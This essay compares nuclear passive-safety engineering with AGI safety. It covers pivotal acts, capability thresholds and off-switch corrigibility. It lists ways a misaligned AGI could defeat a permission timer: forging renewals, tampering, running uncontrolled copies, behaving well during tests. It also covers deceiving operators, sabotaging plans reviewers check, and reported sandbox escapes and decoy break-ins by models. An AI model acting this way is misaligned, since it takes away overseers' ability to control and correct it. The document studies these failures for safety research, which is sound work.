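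In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba (2020) accepts that the core is safe just after the emergency cooling starts. With all the control rods in, the core stays under water and has enough boron to prevent a chain reaction. He is concerned about the recovery, when the water level will eventually rise again, either because the operators raise it on purpose or because of an error or a fault. Once the water overflows the top of the riser, the central channel above the core, natural circulation resumes and may sweep pure water into the core before it has mixed with the rest. The chain reaction could then restart. He writes that nobody can rule out damage to the fuel without a detailed analysis.

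March-Leuba sat on the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but the memo gives his own recommendations. The committee had already concluded that the reactor could operate without undue risk, as World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reported, but it asked to review a recovery strategy that would prevent such an accident. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, a paper in the NRC's files that does not state the agency's position, called for further design changes. In its safety evaluation, the NRC staff deferred these issues until the final operating procedures were ready. March-Leuba was willing to wait until engineers had designed the rest of the plant, as long as the NRC dealt with the risk before licensing anyone to build and run it. The memo therefore raises an open question about the 2020 design and does not show that the accident would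 happen.

Even so, the passive cooling could have worked as designed and put the plant in a state that was dangerous to leave. A long grace period would not have solved that problem. WENRA's working group asks designers to define the final safe state and explain how the plant will reach it.

### A test with four parts

A claim of passive safety is usable when it specifies four things: the hazard, how long the protection lasts, which inputs the protection doesn't need, and which conditions it depends on. The IAEA's definitions of "fail-safe" and "grace period" already require some of these details. The table applies this test to the pebble-bed reactor from the 2023 tests and to the two systems just described.

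| System | Against which hazard | For how long | Without which inputs | Under which conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTR-PM module | Decay heat damaging the fuel | At least the 50 hours that engineers monitored | Helium circulator, feedwater pump, emergency cooling, staff | Shutdown rods in, no large inflow of air or water |
| Isolation condenser, Fukushima unit 1 | Decay heat damaging the fuel | Until the water in its tank runs low | Pumps | All the valves open, and battery power so that they don't close |
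| NuScale emergency cooling, 2020 design | Core overheating after emergency cooling starts | Until the water level rises and circulation resumes | Electricity | Control rods in, no sudden inflow of water without boron |

A system that needs maintenance can still be passive, because maintenance is one of the conditions under which a claim of passive safety holds. For instance, an engineer can say that a valve will open without power or staff provided that somebody has tested it within the past year. A supervisor, however, is an input, and a safeguard that needs one is active.

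The same four questions apply to an AGI. In three hypothetical deployments, an AGI carries out Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act, using nanomachines to destroy the world's GPUs. In each, the main hazard is that the AGI will start killing people.

### An AGI whose safety property people inspect once a year

An AGI's developers might give it a disposition not to kill people, and a team might inspect it once a year to check that the disposition is intact, with nobody watching the AGI between inspections. While the disposition lasts, the AGI is safe against this hazard without any human input, provided the developers built the disposition properly and it also holds in situations they never tested. If all that is true, the AGI should count as passively safe in the engineers' sense despite the yearly inspection, just as a relief valve counts as passive even though it is tested every year.

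But the inspection gives much less protection than it would for a valve. A broken relief valve causes an accident only if the pressure rises before somebody finds the fault. With yearly tests, the failure rate used above and one dangerous rise in pressure every ten years, the chance of an accident is about 0.04 percent a year. The AGI depends on its disposition whenever it chooses an action, so if the disposition fails, the harm may begin at once. At the same failure rate, this has a chance of about 0.9 percent a year, twenty times as high. If the disposition fails in March, an inspection in December comes too late. (The rate is borrowed for comparison only, since nobody knows how often an AGI's dispositions would fail.)

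Inspections would help more if the disposition weakened slowly and showed signs of it, as a corroding pipe does, because the team could then act before the disposition failed. If it failed suddenly during a rapid gain in capability, as Yudkowsky fears, there might be no signs beforehand.

As with a squib valve, the inspectors also can't safely run a full test of the AGI's disposition, because it would give the AGI a real opportunity to kill everybody. A milder test could miss some faults, and an AGI that recognised the test might behave well until it was over. If the inspectors did find a fault, somebody would still have to correct or stop the AGI, and the developers would need to explain how.

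### An AGI that halts unless people renew its permission

The second AGI runs only while people renew its permission every 24 hours. If they don't, a timer cuts it off. People have to act to keep the AGI running but not to stop it, so it stops if they are asleep, dead or cut off from their controls. The timer is like the electromagnet that drops a control rod when the current fails. Its halting function is passive even though people have to do something every day, and the system is fail-safe against a missed renewal.

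Whether it would halt reliably is harder to answer. The timer is a standby device, so the staff can test it by withholding permission, and r × t / 2 gives a first estimate of how often it would be out of order. That estimate assumes that faults happen by chance, as when a valve corrodes, but a misaligned AGI might deliberately defeat the timer. It could forge a renewal, tamper with the timer or run a copy of itself on a computer that the timer doesn't control. It could also halt during tests and wait for a better moment to resist, so even a hundred successful tests would be weak evidence that the timer would stop it.

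The AGI could also deceive the staff into renewing its permission every morning. The IAEA uses "foolproof" for something that stays safe despite well-meant human mistakes. This arrangement protects against the staff's absence, but it isn't foolproof because they could renew the permission by mistake. Even when the timer works, the AGI may have up to 24 hours to do harm before it stops.

A shorter interval would limit that harm but cause more unwanted halts. If the staff accidentally miss one renewal in a thousand, daily renewals give a 31 percent chance of at least one unwanted halt in a year, and hourly renewals make one almost certain. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with passive systems that start at the wrong time, which WENRA's working group warns can have major consequences, such as a loss of pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit.

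The danger of an unwanted halt depends on whether the task can safely be left half-finished. If the timer stops the AGI while it is still designing the nanomachines, the result is some unfinished designs on a computer. If the AGI has already released them, they may keep destroying chips with nobody directing them, or they may stop too and leave enough chips for other developers to build the AGI that the pivotal act was meant to prevent. Those developers would also know that somebody had tried to stop them, and might hurry.

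So stopping could end the danger from this AGI but not from other AGIs. Similarly, a reactor still produces decay heat after its chain reaction ends. To call the whole deployment passively safe, its developers would have to divide the job into stages, make each stage safe to leave unfinished and work out how long it would stay safe. That may be possible for slow work such as research. It seems much harder for destroying chips around the world, which would have to happen quickly, before their owners could protect them.

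The world would have changed while the AGI was off, so restarting it would carry its own risks, as restarting did in NuScale's design. And if the staff know that stopping halfway is dangerous, they will be tempted to renew the permission even when they suspect something is wrong, which weakens the protection when they need it.

### An AGI whose operators must veto harmful actions

The third AGI announces each action ten minutes in advance and goes ahead unless an operator vetoes it, so it also goes ahead if the operator is asleep. Stopping a harmful action therefore depends on a human signal at the moment of danger. The IAEA excludes manual initiation even from its least passive category, so the veto is an active safeguard, however rarely operators have to use it.

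The developers could extend the ten-minute grace period to an hour or a day. That would give the operators more time to think, but the AGI would still carry out the harmful action if they did nothing.

Changing the default so that the AGI may act only after an operator approves would make a bigger difference. The AGI would then stop if the operator fell asleep, just as it would if its permission expired. The operators might read the same announcements and make the same judgements under both rules, but under the approval rule the AGI is passively safe against their absence, provided that it can't get around the rule and that waiting for an answer is itself safe. Neither rule protects against an operator who allows a harmful action because it looked harmless. Classifying the AGI as passively safe doesn't establish whether people could recognise such an action in time, because that depends on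 human abilities.

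## Systems that are safe because they are weak

A system that is safe because it is weak is closer to what nuclear engineers call inherently safe than to what they call passively safe, because the hazard is absent and nobody has to build, test or repair a safeguard against it. But keeping the system weak may still require maintenance.

A plant with nothing combustible in it is safe from fire only until somebody stores paint there, so its owners have to keep combustible things out. The developers of an AI that is safe because it is weak would likewise have to keep it weak, and they could fail by retraining it, connecting it to the internet or running a thousand copies of it. Users might also find prompts that bring out abilities nobody saw in testing. Even an AI that stays the same might become more dangerous as the world changes. For example, an AI that can design a dangerous virus but can't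 make one becomes more dangerous when automated laboratories start taking orders by email.

A strong AI that is locked up is still strong, and the lock is a safeguard that can fail, like the cladding around nuclear fuel. Yudkowsky measures danger as intelligence multiplied by capability, so a brilliant system with no means of acting should in theory be harmless. He doubts that anyone could arrange this in practice, because people would have to read what the system wrote.

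A process can sometimes become less hazardous without producing less. In an example from Nuclear Engineering International, engineers making nitroglycerine from acid and glycerine cut the time the ingredients spent in the reactor from 120 minutes to 2. At the same rate of production, the reactor then held a sixtieth as much material, so a blast wall of reasonable size could protect the operator. The magazine calls the process "safer rather than safe", since some hazard remains. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can similarly get a pivotal act out of an AI too weak to be dangerous.

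### The argument against weak pivotal acts

A weak pivotal act is one that could be performed by an AI that is safe because it is weak. "Weak" describes the AI, so the act itself need not be gentle. In *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a discussion of nanobots that would eat "evil AGIs", one participant considers whether the plan is ruled out because it is illegal or too active, and decides that the defining feature is that the AI is safe because it is weak.

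Yudkowsky's argument that no such act exists has four steps:

1. The act must stop capable rivals who don't want anyone to stop them.
2. People can't do this now without AI.
3. So the AI must do something that people can't.
4. An AI with the abilities to do that could also cause a catastrophe.

In MIRI's edition of his text, he says the rivals are on "roughly the same level as you". A developer who can't overcome them needs a system that can work out what the developer couldn't.

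He has two reasons for thinking this system would be dangerous. First, an AI that burns all GPUs has to be able to build nanotechnology, and its developers have to authorise it to do so. Second, he thinks abilities spread beyond the tasks people want. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones, because both take the same skill. One can add that an AI able to get past the defences of rival laboratories could probably get past its own developers' defences, which are likely to be similar.

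Suppose we could measure an AI's power on a single scale. Let u be the lowest power at which an AI would help people enough to end the danger from other AGIs, and let d be the lowest power at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. A weak pivotal act is possible only if

u < d.

Yudkowsky thinks that u is at least as large as d. People could lower u by doing more of the work themselves, or raise d by making the world harder to attack. The scale is a simplification, since an AI may be very good at chemistry and bad at persuasion, but most objections to his argument amount to claiming that u is lower or d is higher than he thinks.

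### Stopping rivals without a single act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts Yudkowsky's claim that any system weak enough to be safe for that reason is too weak to stop every other AGI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he treats this as a reason not to rely on one actor for the whole change. He instead proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each contribute a part.

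His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Setting this up would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices and installed them in their own territories.

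Critch thinks the process would be safer because it could be done piece by piece, and easier because it wouldn't constantly alarm everyone else. A laboratory that planned to burn the world's GPUs would frighten its competitors into hurrying. In an earlier essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he also says that members of such a team would distrust one another and feel pressure to use a powerful technology before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves.

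This is an objection to the first step of Yudkowsky's argument. Rivals resist partly because of what somebody plans to do to them. For example, a company that would fight to protect its chips might well agree to a security standard.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether making the internet that secure would take AGIs with superhuman skill at security, who would control the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vague plans only sound less frightening. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China. Others doubted that anyone could make the monitoring secure, because software that inspects so much complicated data would give a strong AI many chances to hack it.

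These replies weaken the immune system example more than the idea of a process. Critch had asked his readers to take the example for granted, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination. But sharing the work among institutions doesn't make it easier. If the monitoring system has to outwit a strong AI, somebody still has to run an AI strong enough to do that. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defense system" because it leaves open what form the protection takes, but still expects such a system to need a capable, aligned AI.

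A process is more likely to help through the order of its steps. Weak tools could improve computer security first, which would raise d before anyone built a stronger system. Agreements between states could lower u by reducing the number of rivals anyone had to stop.

Regulation is the most familiar version of this idea. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* notes that the leading laboratories apparently don't plan a pivotal act, and proposes global rules on hardware and data instead. A commenter objected that permanent enforcement would need a society more stable than any state has ever been, and that such stability might also preserve a bad government forever. The author replied that the proposal was not a ban on all AGI.

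Yudkowsky thinks that powerful actors can only delay AGI by refraining from building it, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* defends this view and expects that someone in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually build an AGI.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that persuading the world not to build powerful AI would be very hard. But he thinks a policy restricting powerful computers has a better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He also points out that a laboratory strong enough to impose such a policy by force could impose anything else, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

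MIRI has since campaigned for an international treaty to stop the development of such systems. A treaty negotiated without AI would make Yudkowsky's claim about weak pivotal acts irrelevant without refuting it, because the claim is about a situation in which people can't solve the problem on their own and are waiting for AI to help. Only a case where people fail alone but succeed with the help of an AI that is still harmless would refute it.

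### Narrow tools

Yudkowsky's second and third steps rely on the word "can't". He means that people can't work out how to stop their rivals, but people also fail because they lack time, workers, money or agreement. A database can keep track of ten million chips, which a clerk can't do by hand, and people don't consider the database dangerous. So an AI wouldn't necessarily have to outthink people to do something they can't.

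An AI that outthinks people may still be harmless. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in answer to critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve that problem. AlphaFold 2 solved it without being able to hack a computer or deceive its operators. It is far better than people at a hard scientific task but still safe because it is weak in other ways, at least in the sense that it won't do harm by pursuing its own aims.

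AlphaFold 2 doesn't stop anybody from building an AGI. The fourth step therefore has to be a claim about the abilities needed to overcome rivals, since superhuman ability at other things needn't be dangerous. One of the DeepMind researchers thought there might be engineering solutions that don't require an AI with much general-purpose agency, the ability to pursue goals across many kinds of situations.

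Yudkowsky also objects to narrow tools. A developer can train an AI safely and cheaply on a task that it can fail a million times, but "you don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", because people will notice. So the AI has to rely on general skill for a task it has never practised.

Christiano disagrees with this account of how developers will build such systems. He expects them to train AIs on small tasks that give quick feedback, then combine the abilities the AIs learn in large projects, with many people involved at first. Under this approach, no AI would have to practise building nanotechnology from start to finish.

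The two sides also disagree about how far skills carry over to new kinds of problem. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* accepts that they do to some extent, but not "readily". A commenter replies that AI companies train their models on as many kinds of problem as they can because they want skills to carry over, so a model will pick up some skills that its developers deliberately left out. That is a good reason to doubt that the usual commercial models will be narrow. A developer who wanted a narrow tool might still be able to build one, though it would be a less useful product.

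A narrow tool's output can also be dangerous, just as the nitroglycerine factory's product is still explosive. A tool that designs nanomachines may have no aims of its own, but anyone who gets hold of the designs could use them to kill. Such a tool would be safe against misalignment, but people could still cause a catastrophe with it.

### Money and cooperation

*Why can't we buy a pivotal event* asks whether people could use a safely weak AI to gain power and then use that power to destroy the world's GPUs. An AI that was good at trading or inventing products might earn a fortune without being able to overpower anybody. But more money wouldn't solve the problem, because large governments already have fortunes and none of them can simply pay for the GPUs to disappear. The owners don't want to sell, and manufacturers would use the money to make more GPUs.

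AI might instead help people to cooperate, as several of the DeepMind researchers suggested. Christiano argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger without any pivotal act, for example by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have exploited to grow. None of these has to be decisive alone. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, so in effect he expects u to be less than d.

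Yudkowsky scorns the milder proposals. His example is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter, which he says would be "cool" but wouldn't stop the next developer.

The answer depends on why people aren't cooperating. If two governments want a treaty but each fears that the other will cheat, a tool that detects hidden computing centres might be enough, and it could be quite weak. If a government doesn't want the treaty, the AI would have to change that government's mind. An AI that could reliably do that would be dangerous in itself. Yudkowsky's list of systems that could kill everybody includes one "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery".

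### Plans that people can check

People might also have a strong AI write a plan, which they would then check and carry out themselves. This wouldn't make the AI weak, but it might give people the benefits of its intelligence without letting it act.

The proposal relies on checking being easier than inventing, which it often is. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, whether or not the person who supplied the numbers is honest. Christiano says that checking is much easier in virtually every area of research and development, and he considers Yudkowsky overconfident in denying that people could check an AI's proposals. Both DeepMind comments on this point also disagree with Yudkowsky, one for the same reason and one because of the pivotal-act framing.

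Yudkowsky argues, in a passage quoted by a commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, that an AI whose actions you can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans at the task. He adds that you couldn't predict every effect of a plan even if it came from an untrustworthy person only as clever as you. The commenter is more sceptical of this argument than of Yudkowsky's others, but thinks people might need months or years to understand a nanotechnology design well enough to establish that the machines would attack only GPUs, and not people or the AGI's off switch.

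The multiplication is easy to check because there is nothing to check beyond whether the answer is correct. With the nanomachines, people need to know both that the design works and that it does nothing else that is harmful. They can test whether a machine destroys a chip, but no short test shows that it will never do anything else.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a misaligned AI sabotages every plan and the reviewers catch the sabotage nine times in ten. If they stop the project when they first catch it, a sabotaged plan gets through with a probability of 10 percent. If they ask for another plan after each rejection, up to 20 plans, the probability that they eventually accept a sabotaged one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. (This assumes that the AI doesn't learn from its rejections, which would raise the figure.)

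Checkable plans are therefore most promising where wrong answers are easy to recognise, as in some mathematics, and where reviewers have time. Errors in a plan for a pivotal act may be hard to recognise, and reviewers may not have time to find them, at least if rivals catch up as quickly as Yudkowsky expects.

### The DeepMind poll

The eight DeepMind researchers who commented on Yudkowsky's list in 2022 disagreed about whether a pivotal AGI operates in a dangerous regime, but one who rejected the pivotal-act framing accepted that such an AGI is not passively safe. They also disagreed about the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records four comments on this claim. Three agree with it, one if "pivotal act" means a single powerful action, one if the act must prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and one with reservations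 about cooperation. The fourth disagrees and suggests that people might not need to use even narrow AI.

So the disagreement was largely about how much the act has to accomplish, which determines u. The comments on whether narrow AI is enough are similar. Two agree with Yudkowsky that it isn't. Three disagree, but two of those call it a problem to work on and don't claim to have a solution.

The poll is weak evidence of who is right. Some of the eight respondents answered from one-sentence summaries, and the team said afterwards that it should have asked separately whether each claim was true and how much it mattered for the risk. The respondents spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind, and may have changed their minds since 2022. But the team also listed the questions behind its disagreements, and two of them still matter for weak systems: whether AI becomes useful for alignment and cooperation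 before or after it learns advanced deception, and whether developers will know how capable their models are.

### Inability as a safety argument

AI companies already use weakness as a safety argument. They set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test each new model, and argue that a model below a threshold can't cause the harm in question. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

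Many of these thresholds concern what a criminal or a hostile state could do with the model, while Yudkowsky worries about what a misaligned AI would do on its own. These dangers overlap, since a model that can break into computers for a criminal may also be able to do it for its own purposes.

By September 2026, OpenAI could no longer argue that its models were safe because they were too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks. According to a Korean account of its announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Earlier models had reached only "High". Astra could find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser and turn it into a working attack without a person directing each step. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well as before release.

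OpenAI gave the same rating to a variant of Astra for security researchers, announced on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Only vetted customers can use it. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI rated it "High" for biology and chemistry and below "High" for AI self-improvement. A model can therefore be weak in one respect and dangerous in another, so a claim that it is safe because it is weak should name the hazard, as the IAEA wanted engineers to do when they called a plant inherently safe.

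On one set of tests, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and none of the 15 hardest. But 15 failures are weak evidence that it can't solve challenges that hard. A model with an independent 18 percent chance of solving each one would still fail all 15 about one time in twenty.

OpenAI now has to rely partly on the model's behaviour. In tests with decoy systems outside the assigned task, GPT-6 Cyber broke into the decoys 0.07 percent of the time when it had no explicit safety instructions, compared with 49.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the instructions, it never did. This is a great improvement, but a model too weak to break in would be safe in a different way, because it would cause no break-ins however many opportunities it had. At a rate of 0.07 percent, 10,000 similar opportunities would lead to about seven break-ins.

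The same abilities help defenders. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and that the browser's maker, Mozilla, has begun to release fixes. Mozilla has also worked with Anthropic's models. A Mozilla engineer says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. This resembles a small part of Critch's process, in which many organisations make the internet harder to attack and so raise d. But these tools are already dangerous in the wrong hands, and they are far from able to stop other developers from building AGI.

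### Biology, AI research and hidden abilities

Anthropic can still argue that its models are too weak to help with some biological and chemical weapons. Its upper threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. In September 2026, the company found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not CB-2. In November, it found that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either.

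thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence. Teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. On the other hand, the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. So the model was much more helpful than its predecessor but still had poor scientific judgement.

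The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would give warning before a later model crossed it. A claim that a system is safe because it is weak is hard to check if nobody knows in advance what level of capability would be unsafe.

He disputes the company's finding on AI research more firmly. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had just estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close. The ability to speed up AI research matters especially for safety through weakness, because an AI that is harmless itself can still hasten the arrival of a dangerous one.

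Anthropic's case about misalignment also rests partly on its models' limited abilities. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists ways it might be wrong, including that the models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

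Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5.1 at finding security flaws, so it probably escaped less often because it was less inclined to, not because it was less able.

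Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* had already argued that the company's tests for misalignment work largely because its models cannot hide it, and that this is becoming less reliable. If a model can hide what it is able and inclined to do, its developers can learn little from a failed task or a low rate of escape about how it will behave when it thinks nobody is testing it.

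## Safety properties the AGI would have to keep by itself

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky didn't say which "design properties" would keep a pivotal AGI safe. Soon afterwards, he published a list of candidates in an online novel he was co-writing. The passage was reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* (2022). In it, the engineers of a more careful civilisation work out how they would build an AI for one dangerous task if they ever had to do it in a hurry. They think it would otherwise be unwise to build one, whatever the safeguards.

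The list is about corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down and to help them do so. Of its fifteen or so principles, four matter most here. The AI's task should be limited in time, area and effort. For example, an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron, but not how full or for how long, floods the workshop. The AI should have a low impact, changing little beyond what almost any ordinary way of doing the task would change. It should let people switch it off, and build off switches into the machines and plans it makes. Operators should do crucial pieces of the thinking themselves where they can do so without making the AI uselessly slow.

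Before publishing his principles, Yudkowsky challenged readers in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* to write a better list. Jan Kulveit answered with fifteen items he had put together in about forty minutes, and one commenter called his list the best so far. Yudkowsky's principles mostly limit what the AI tries to do. Kulveit also suggests penalizing the AI for acquiring resources and for long reasoning, and surrounding it with other systems, such as small, fast watchdogs that react to unusual behaviour and a separate "translator" that explains the AI's thinking to people.

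Kulveit's strangest item is an AI whose final goal is to stop existing and whose simplest way to do so is to finish its task. A commenter objected that a strong AI of this kind might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild the AI. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends a related design, arguing that an AI that escaped human control would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. Such an AI might also manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein considers this problem less serious than earlier critics did. For a pivotal act, the developers would also have to keep the AI away from its off switch until it had finished the task.

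### How the properties could wear away

A task that is limited when the AGI starts could become open-ended as circumstances change. Suppose the task is to destroy the world's GPUs, and manufacturers make more after the AGI starts. The AGI either stops with the job undone or treats the new chips as part of its task, which gives it a reason to watch every chip factory indefinitely. The developers could tell it to stop after a month, but a pivotal act is supposed to prevent anyone from building a lethal AGI later, and that purpose has no natural end.

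A low-impact constraint may stop working as the AI learns. Yudkowsky points out that developers have to define "impact" before they know which concepts the AI will use to describe the world. If they penalise changes to the objects that the AI recognises during training, and it later learns to think in terms of molecules, the penalty may not cover changes at that scale. A crude definition can also be dangerous from the start. An AI that has to cure somebody's cancer and minimise the effects of the cure might make sure the patient dies anyway.

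An off switch can lose its effect when the AI modifies itself or builds successors. If the enchanted broom has animated ten more brooms, switching off the first one doesn't stop the flood. Switching off a pivotal AGI that has released nanomachines would leave the same problem on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky's fictional engineers regard a working off switch as a simple, solved problem and say that anybody who couldn't solve it would obviously die, but he and several colleagues had tried to solve it and failed.

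### An agent that is indifferent to its off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) includes maintenance in its definition of a corrigible AI. Such an AI should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tell its programmers. When it changes itself or builds new systems, it should also preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down.

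"Corrigibility" studies an agent that gives every outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The agent's programmers want it to follow one scoring rule, U<sub>N</sub>, during normal work, and another, U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down, once somebody presses a shutdown button. Switching rules this way gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If it expects 10 from working and 0 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting people to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Setting both values at 10 helps only until one of the expected scores changes.

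The authors therefore adapt a method by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, called utility indifference. For each action a, they add a correction to the score the agent gets if somebody presses the button:

f(a) = expected U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses it − expected U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does.

The agent then expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after a press, because f depends only on what the agent did earlier, and carrying on can't increase f.

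Unfortunately, the agent also won't sacrifice anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery, and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will press the button. Software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write, so normal work is worth 99 with it and 100 without it. After a press, U<sub>S</sub> is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running.

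| Software | Score if nobody presses | Score after a press, without f | Expected score without f | Correction f | Expected score with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 49.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 1,100 | 100 |

With the correction, the agent saves one point of effort by writing software that ignores the button, instead of the obedient software it would otherwise write. It does this because the correction fully compensates the agent for the harm done by machines that nobody can stop, however large that harm is.

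This agent might start with a working off switch and lose it through neglect, without attacking the switch or deceiving anybody. Each time it rewrites part of itself or builds something new, it leaves out the switch if that is even slightly more convenient.

The agent isn't truly indifferent to whether the button is pressed, either. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score if nobody presses is 10. The correction also gives it 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

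Soares and colleagues left open how many resources an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour while otherwise pursuing its normal goal. An agent that had to preserve it no matter what might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes one of the original requirements, that an agent must never try to cause its own shutdown. It allows an agent to encourage people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This seems sensible for an AGI that has to maintain its own safety properties, because asking people to stop it may be the best thing it can do after finding a fault it can't repair.

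### Deferring because of uncertainty

An AI might instead value its off switch because the people who control the switch know something the AI doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth

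- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a human who always decides correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to the human beats the next best option by 6, because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. So the robot, unlike the indifferent agent, has a reason to keep its off switch working.

The robot's reason to defer weakens as it learns. If it becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9, so the gain from deferring is only 0.2. At 100 percent, the gain is zero.

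If the human makes mistakes, the gain from deferring can become negative. Suppose the human decides wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad. When the robot is 60 percent sure, deferring is still worth 4.6, much more than acting or switching off. When it is 99 percent sure, deferring is worth about 8.9 and acting 9.7, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. With these numbers, acting becomes better than deferring at about 95 percent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

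An AI is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. However, a pivotal AGI might come to see its operators as similarly unfit to switch it off. It would probably know far more about nanotechnology than they did, but it might still be wrong about what they wanted.

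The game also assumes that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an AI to do that as a difficult open problem. Christiano argues in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017) that the AI's way of working out what people want will inevitably be slightly wrong. If the AI defers to its operators only because it estimates that deferring serves their values, even a small error could make them adversaries.

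### An AI that helps to correct its own flaws

Christiano thinks developers can aim for something more forgiving. If an AI wants to do what its overseer wants, it will turn off when the overseer wants it to, and nobody has to balance its incentives exactly. Even an AI with a rough idea of the overseer's wishes can tell that the overseer would prefer it to have a more accurate one, so it should help to improve itself and build successors that serve the overseer better.

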